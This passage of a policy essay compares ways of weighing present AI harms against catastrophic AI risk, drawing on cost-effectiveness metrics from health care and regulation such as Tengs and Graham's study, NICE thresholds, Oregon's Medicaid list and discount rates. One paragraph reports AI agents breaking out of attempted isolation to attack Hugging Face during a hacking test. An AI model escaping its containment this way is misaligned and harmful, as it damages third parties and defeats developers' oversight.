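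The surveyed experts expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures to reduce the severity of each of the 24 risks by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. But the survey didn't specify the measures. An expert on discrimination may have imagined audits of hiring software, while an expert on weapons may have imagined controls on biological knowledge. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that a single set of policies would reduce every risk.

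Some risks also move from one category to the other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them. AI safety researchers had warned for years about systems escaping their developers' control, which many people had regarded as science fiction. After the break-in, it was also an ordinary security problem with a real victim, and a government with separate offices for present and future harms would have had to decide which one should respond. No one died, and the incident doesn't show that p is high. But better isolation and monitoring of AI agents would now protect companies from a kind of attack that has already happened, whatever anyone believes about extinction.

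### Rules that set the two aims against each other

Some rules reduce one kind of harm by increasing another, and a larger budget would not remove the conflict. For example, suppose a rule delays every highly capable model by six months for extra tests, and one of these models would have prevented 2,000 deaths a year by improving medical diagnosis. The delay then leads to 1,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. In expectation, the tests save more lives than this only if they reduce the chance of an event that kills 10 million people by more than 0.01 percentage points. If that chance is 1% without the tests, they need to remove a hundredth of it to break even, but if it is 0.01%, they need to remove all of it.

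A second conflict concerns *open models*, which anyone can download and modify. Outside researchers can examine them for bias, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a technology company. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. A ban on open release of the most capable models might prevent a catastrophe but leave more power with a few companies. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave concentrated power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, under the survey's broad definition, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The ban could therefore increase one long-run risk while reducing another, and also take useful models away from people now.

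Monitoring users is harder still. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are trying to make a biological weapon. Its software detects 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. If the company suspends everyone it flags, it wrongly suspends about 100,000 people, or some 1,100 for each dangerous user it stops. If each dangerous user had a one in a million chance of killing 10 million people, stopping one would prevent ten expected deaths, and the company would wrongly suspend about 110 people for each expected death it prevented. Human reviewers could correct many of the mistakes, but only by reading private conversations. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about surveillance suggests that a government with access to such a system might create a new long-run risk.

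The mistakes might also fall more heavily on some groups. Silva cites studies of toxicity filters and alignment training that found these safeguards harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. An official who counted only the harmful messages the filters stopped would overlook this harm.

Not every omission reflects a conflict of this kind. Silva points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons but none for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, since it has an ethics committee review cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination. Other companies could add a similar rule without weakening their limits on weapons. This would take some staff time, but no one would have to decide how much discrimination is as bad as a pandemic.

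### Ordinary risk analysis

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides could settle much of their quarrel with methods that companies already use. They would place each risk on a grid by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Extinction caused by AI might be unlikely but extremely harmful, while discrimination is almost certain but less harmful. They point out that a chemical company can prepare both for spills this year and for long-term changes that threaten its whole business. Managers who have dealt with both would match their effort to the size of each risk and check that the responses fit together, rather than accuse one another of causing a distraction. They could accept a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

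The proposal gives both sides specific claims to dispute. A critic could say that extinction should be rated less likely, and a supporter could answer with evidence instead of defending her motives. Sætra and Danaher admit that this won't satisfy everyone. Some scholars consider the choice of which risks to measure political, and the linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The method assumes that the two sides trust each other enough to fill in the grid together.

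A grid also doesn't determine how to divide a budget. Many organisations multiply a likelihood score by an impact score, both from 1 to 5. Present harms that scored 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact would get 10 points, while a catastrophe that scored 1 and 5 would get 5. But suppose an impact of 2 means 300 deaths and an impact of 5 means 10 million. On the impact scale, the catastrophe is two and a half times as bad, although it would kill more than 33,000 times as many people. Multiplying the scores creates a master metric, and a poor one, because nobody deliberately chose its exchange rates between harms.

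The survey of 272 experts shows how difficult it is to build a better scale. Saeri and colleagues put more than a million deaths on the same level as more than $100 billion in losses. If those two thresholds are equally bad, a death is worth $100,000, a hundredth of the usual American figure. The researchers acknowledge that the levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm. On this scale, the experts rated false information, which already causes harm, almost as severe as dangerous AI capabilities, at 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts named the risks that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that the scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that people judge risks outside their own field differently.

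Risk analysis is most useful for finding out whether reducing present harms conflicts with reducing catastrophic risks. When officials list how each measure would affect both, they may find that they can require incident reports or improve security without deciding which harm is worse. They still need a way to compare the harms when they divide a fixed budget, delay a useful system, restrict open models or monitor users. These are a minority of the decisions considered here, but they include some of the most expensive and intrusive.

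The agency faces only a partial conflict, since MIXED achieves about two-thirds of PRESENT's benefits and 70% of CATASTROPHE's for the same money. If a better package achieved 98% of both, it would be the best choice at every p from 0.01% to 1%, whether 50 or 1,000 refusals are as bad as one death, so the agency could adopt it without settling either number. With MIXED, the agency still has to consider what it is giving up.

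## Whether common metrics make public decisions more consistent and accountable

The agency could look at how common metrics have worked elsewhere when it decides how to divide money between refusals and p. Monists say that without a common metric, officials spend inconsistently and hide their reasons. Pluralists say that a metric hides value judgements inside technical figures and leaves out whatever is hard to count. Both claims can be checked against the record, because governments have used such metrics for decades, mostly in health care and environmental regulation.

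### What Americans paid to save a year of life

The best-known evidence of inconsistency is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues. They collected published estimates of what 587 measures in the United States cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life. The median cost was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

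Tengs and Graham then used national figures for 185 of the measures to estimate how many lives were lost because of this spread. In a summary for the NCPA, a free-market research group, Tengs wrote that these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money, spent on the most cost-effective of them, would have saved 1,230,000 years. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of them went unscreened, while heart transplants cost $158,000. Shifting the money to the most cost-effective measures would have saved 60,200 more people each year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder".

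Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, found a serious flaw in this claim. Heinzerling (2002) explains in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and that the government had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs and Graham assumed that at least 59 of the others were at least partly in use, so they may have "reallocated" money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that experts had estimated how far companies adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002) objected in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* that neither Tengs nor Graham would tell her which controls these were.

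Some of the spread also came from disagreement among analysts. Two estimates for the same arsenic controls at glass factories were $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. A control on a toxic chemical may also prevent non-fatal illness and protect rivers, which a count of life-years leaves out, so a high cost per life-year can mean that officials wanted other benefits too.

Heinzerling's criticism refutes the claim that regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year, but it weakens the general finding less. More than half of the additional lives saved would come from expanding medical measures, and the regulations Tengs counted as implemented accounted for only $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. It is hard to think of a value that justifies leaving a fifth of black newborns unscreened when screening costs so little. A common metric is good at revealing such omissions.

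### Britain's price for a year of health

Tengs and Graham studied decisions that many separate bodies had made without a common rule. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a rule to decide which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. If a new medicine costs £60,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. NICE compares that figure with a threshold, which ministers raised in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, argues that applying the same rule to every treatment makes decisions more consistent and predictable.

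In practice NICE has applied the threshold loosely. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals* cites evidence that its committees became more likely to reject a medicine than to accept it only above about £40,000 per QALY. NICE also has several official exceptions, such as accepting higher prices for the most severe diseases and between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY for extremely rare ones. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* finds that NICE combines a concern for total health with concerns for equality and for the worst off, and that these don't fit together well. NICE therefore uses a common unit without being strictly monist. The unit still makes it possible to estimate how much health other patients lose through each exception. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* calculates that for every QALY gained from a medicine for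 a very rare disease, other patients probably lose between 6 and 60 QALYs.

The threshold had little evidence behind it. According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), the original range came from the judgement of NICE's early members and advisers, because nobody then knew how much health the NHS gave up when it paid for a new medicine. Researchers have since estimated that the NHS can produce a QALY for about £13,000, though *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists estimates from £5,000 to about £18,000. If £13,000 is right, other patients lose 2.7 QALYs for each one gained from a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY.

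The government raised the threshold as part of a trade deal, not because of new evidence about health. In return, the United States agreed not to put tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. An analysis in *The BMJ*, summarised by BMJ Group, estimates that the whole deal could cause 229,000 additional deaths by 2036 by diverting money from other care. The government told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal wouldn't take essential funding from frontline services. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* points out that the analysis assumes a fixed NHS budget and leaves out the health benefits of the new medicines. The same method would attribute 110,000 to 130,000 deaths to recent pay rises for junior doctors, which no one describes as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19.

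This episode supports both sides. Because NICE had a published threshold, critics could say what the change might cost and other researchers could check their reasoning. Nobody could have done either if ministers had simply told officials to be more generous to drug companies. But the common unit didn't stop ministers from setting the threshold to suit a trade negotiation. The consistency was also limited to what NICE assesses. Medicines account for less than 12% of NHS spending, and the health service rarely tests its largest cost, salaries, in the same way.

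### Oregon's two lists

At the end of the 1980s, Oregon wanted to offer public health insurance to more poor people by paying for fewer treatments. In 1990 a commission ranked about 2,000 procedures using a formula based on cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), so that legislators could fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

In 1991, the physician David Hadorn pointed out that ranking treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) had put capping a tooth one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman. Capping a tooth cost $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four years. The surgery cost $4,015 and improved it by 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to a little under $120 per QALY, so by the formula, one operation did about as much good as capping 105 teeth for the same price. Hadorn thought the formula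 ignored the *rule of rescue*, people's strong sense that they must save an identifiable person in danger.

The commission quickly abandoned its first list, which was based on poor data and so wasn't a fair test of cost-effectiveness. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the list with published studies and found a correlation of −0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For the second list, of about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, the commissioners stopped following the formula and relied much more on their own judgement and on public meetings. This list came closer to the cost-effectiveness ranking that the formula was meant to produce, with a correlation of 0.39 with the published studies.

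In 1992 the federal government rejected the second list too, because it thought the ranking discriminated against disabled people. The ranking relied partly on how the public rated life with various conditions. If people rate life with a certain disability at half of full health, saving the life of someone who has it counts for half as much as saving the life of someone in full health. This is the kind of value judgement pluralists warn about, and few people would have noticed it in a table of treatments. The objection was still being raised in 2024, when a consumer advocate included the 1992 rejection letter with *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, her testimony for a bill in Oregon's legislature.

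### What a distant benefit is worth today

Anyone who adds up costs and benefits over many years also has to choose a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people wait for it. If the rate is r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth this much now:

B/(1 + r)^t

The OMB, the White House budget office, has told US agencies how to analyse regulations since the 1980s. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told them to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. As the American Action Forum explains, the 3% rate represents how much people prefer consumption now to later, and the 7% rate is the average return on private investment before tax. A new version in November 2023 replaced both with 2%, and lower rates for very distant effects. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the OMB withdrew the new version in February 2025 and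 restored the old one. By then, the new rate had applied to proposed rules for less than a year.

The second column below shows what $1 billion due in 100 years is worth at each rate. The third column is about the agency's packages again, with p at 0.1%. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the deaths from present harms would happen now, the catastrophe would happen in 50 years, and only deaths count.

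| Discount rate | Value today of $1 billion due in 100 years | Package that prevents the most discounted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | CATASTROPHE |
| 2% | $138 million | MIXED |
| 3% | $52 million | MIXED |
| 7% | $1.2 million | PRESENT |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% makes the present value of the distant benefit about 120 times smaller. An official could therefore reverse the agency's choice without changing her stated assumptions about p, refusals or the value of a life.

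Discounting lives is more controversial than discounting money. Heinzerling notes that at 5%, the rate Tengs and Graham used, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Tengs defended discounting with an argument called the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If money earns interest and future lives count in full, a government can always save more lives by investing its money and waiting, so it never saves anyone. Heinzerling answered that saving lives may become more expensive, and that some deaths can be prevented only by acting now. Her second point applies to AI, because an agency that invests a billion dollars for 50 years can't use the proceeds to prevent a catastrophe in the tenth year.

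Groups on opposite sides of politics agree that the discount rate isn't purely technical. CEI, a free-market group, calls it a normative choice by the analyst in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*. In *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, environmental researchers at EDGI welcome the 2% rate because it makes analyses more favourable to policies that protect future generations. A common rate made agencies consistent with one another in any given year, but it couldn't ensure consistency between successive governments.

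### Ackerman and Heinzerling's critique, and Sunstein's answer

The economist Frank Ackerman and Heinzerling made the broadest case against pricing in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that prices for life, health and nature are largely arbitrary, that discounting makes the future almost worthless, and that analysts give most weight to what they can count, which is usually the costs to business. They later argued, with a colleague, that cost-benefit analysis would not have supported some rules that people now admire, such as the strict limits the United States placed on vinyl chloride in factories in 1974.

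By contrast, Graham, who from 2001 to 2006 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, reports in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that cost-benefit analysis also helped protect life-saving rules in an administration friendly to business. Both accounts could be right, since an analysis can save a rule whose benefits are easy to measure and defeat one whose benefits are still uncertain, as those of limiting vinyl chloride were in 1974.

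Sunstein, who later ran the same office, answered *Priceless* in a 2005 review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. He defends the method most firmly when the people a rule protects also pay for it, as when cleaner water raises water bills. He argues that forcing them to pay more for a small reduction in risk than they think it is worth does not help them, especially if they are poor. But he accepts that the method gives much less guidance when someone else pays, when citizens want to protect something for reasons unrelated to what they would pay as consumers, or when nobody can assign probabilities.

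AI policy seems to fall under all three. Employers and software companies would pay for much of the protection against wrongful refusals, many citizens object to discrimination whatever its price, and informed people can't agree on p. Someone who accepts Sunstein's defence therefore still has reason to treat a total for the agency's packages as one piece of evidence rather than the final decision.

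### What two governments priced when they regulated AI

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a company would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical high-risk system, worth around €170,000, comply with the law. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission described the main benefits, such as safer products and fewer violations of rights, in words. It did not estimate how many wrongful refusals the Act would prevent or what preventing one was worth.

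The Commission's figures couldn't show whether the Act was worth its cost, because they covered costs but not benefits. They mattered more to its scope, since the cost of regulating every AI system helped the Commission argue for strict duties only on high-risk systems. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, used the supporting study to claim that it would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, but the study's researchers replied that the think tank had misread their work. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models, which the 2021 assessment hadn't covered, so Europe's main rules on catastrophic risk from AI became law without a cost estimate from the Commission.

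California's privacy agency estimated the costs and benefits of rules on automated decisions together with those of rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The benefit it valued in dollars was mainly the prevention of cybercrime. It described only in words what people would gain from learning how a system had judged them or from opting out. In May 2025, the agency narrowed the rules on automated decisions. Its staff estimated that the change would cut those rules' first-year cost to businesses from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

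Here the prices probably did influence the result, although the governor and some legislators had also pressed the agency to do less. Anyone could see how much businesses would save, but not how much protection workers and applicants would lose. Leaving that harm out of the calculation made it easier to trade away, although people who dislike putting a price on justice might hope that leaving it out would protect it from trade-offs.

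The agency could have given readers a break-even figure instead of a full price. If preventing a wrongful refusal is worth $10,000, the original rules would have had to prevent 83,400 refusals to justify their first-year cost, and the narrower ones 14,300. A reader who rejects the $10,000 figure can instead work out what value the rules imply. If the narrower rules prevented 5,000 refusals in that year, the state would be treating each one as worth at least $28,600. The reader can then judge whether that is too much without accepting anyone's theory of value.

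### Whether the public accepts explicit prices

Officials who rely on a price may lose the public's trust, even if the price is sound. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tested this in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars on a transplant for a dying boy or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a *taboo trade-off*, because it weighs something sacred against money. Many participants condemned the administrator if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide to save the boy than if he decided at once.

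Other participants read about an administrator who had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver. They thought better of him if he took a long time to make this *tragic trade-off*, a choice between two sacred things. Tetlock later reported that people also object less when officials describe a choice between lives and money in vague moral language. This rewards officials for hiding the price they put on lives, so openness may be unpopular.

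In a similar experiment, also published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished a car company more severely if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives at stake. An AI company might conclude that it should never write such a comparison down.

People were reacting to invented stories, and real institutions have survived using explicit prices. NICE has used one for most of its existence, but its exceptions are largely for cases where refusing treatment would cause the most outrage, such as severe or very rare diseases. Tetlock's distinction also suggests that the agency would do better to publish a rate of refusals per death than a price in dollars, because comparing injustice with loss of life is closer to a tragic choice than to a taboo one. Nobody seems to have tested how people react to that comparison.

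### Decisions without a metric, and safeguards for both

England has also tried paying for medicines without a threshold. After public anger at NICE's refusals, the government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund, which spent £1.27 billion between 2010 and 2016 on drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The government put the fund under NICE's control in 2016. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues examined 47 of its approved uses in 2017. Only 18 had evidence that patients lived longer, typically by about three months. The fund was one scheme, created under political pressure, and doctors with more time and a fixed budget might have chosen better. Still, discretion without a metric mostly favoured one group of patients at the expense of others whom nobody was campaigning for, and it didn't protect the values that a metric leaves out.

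Having a metric also does not guarantee that officials use it well. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the American evidence in 2008 and found little sign that economic analysis had substantially improved regulations, partly because much of the analysis was poor. Neither approach has a good enough record for officials to work without oversight.

Publishing the inputs is probably the most useful check. If Tengs and Graham had listed which controls they assumed were in use, Heinzerling could have settled her main question quickly. Britain's health department assessed the effects of the drug-pricing deal but had not published its assessment when *The BMJ*'s analysis appeared. Even critics of the figure of 229,000 deaths think the department should publish it. Officials who rely on judgement can also publish which considerations they weighed and which options they rejected.

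Oregon's present system combines judgement with regular review. According to HERC's *Prioritized List Overview*, the commission that now ranks treatments meets in public and reviews the whole list every two years. Legislators decide how far down the list to fund, but they can't move a treatment up or down it. This makes it harder for a campaign to obtain an exception for one group that quietly leaves other patients worse off. An AI agency could likewise have one body rank the packages and another set the budget.

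Officials should also show how their decision depends on the disputed numbers. A table of discount rates like the one above takes a few minutes to make, and it shows that MIXED prevents the most discounted deaths at 2% and 3% but not at 7%. The agency could also list the effects it hasn't priced and say how large each would have to be to change the choice. An official who uses no metric can do almost the same by naming the facts that would have led her to choose another package. She is then as open to correction as the analyst, provided someone outside the agency has the power to question her.
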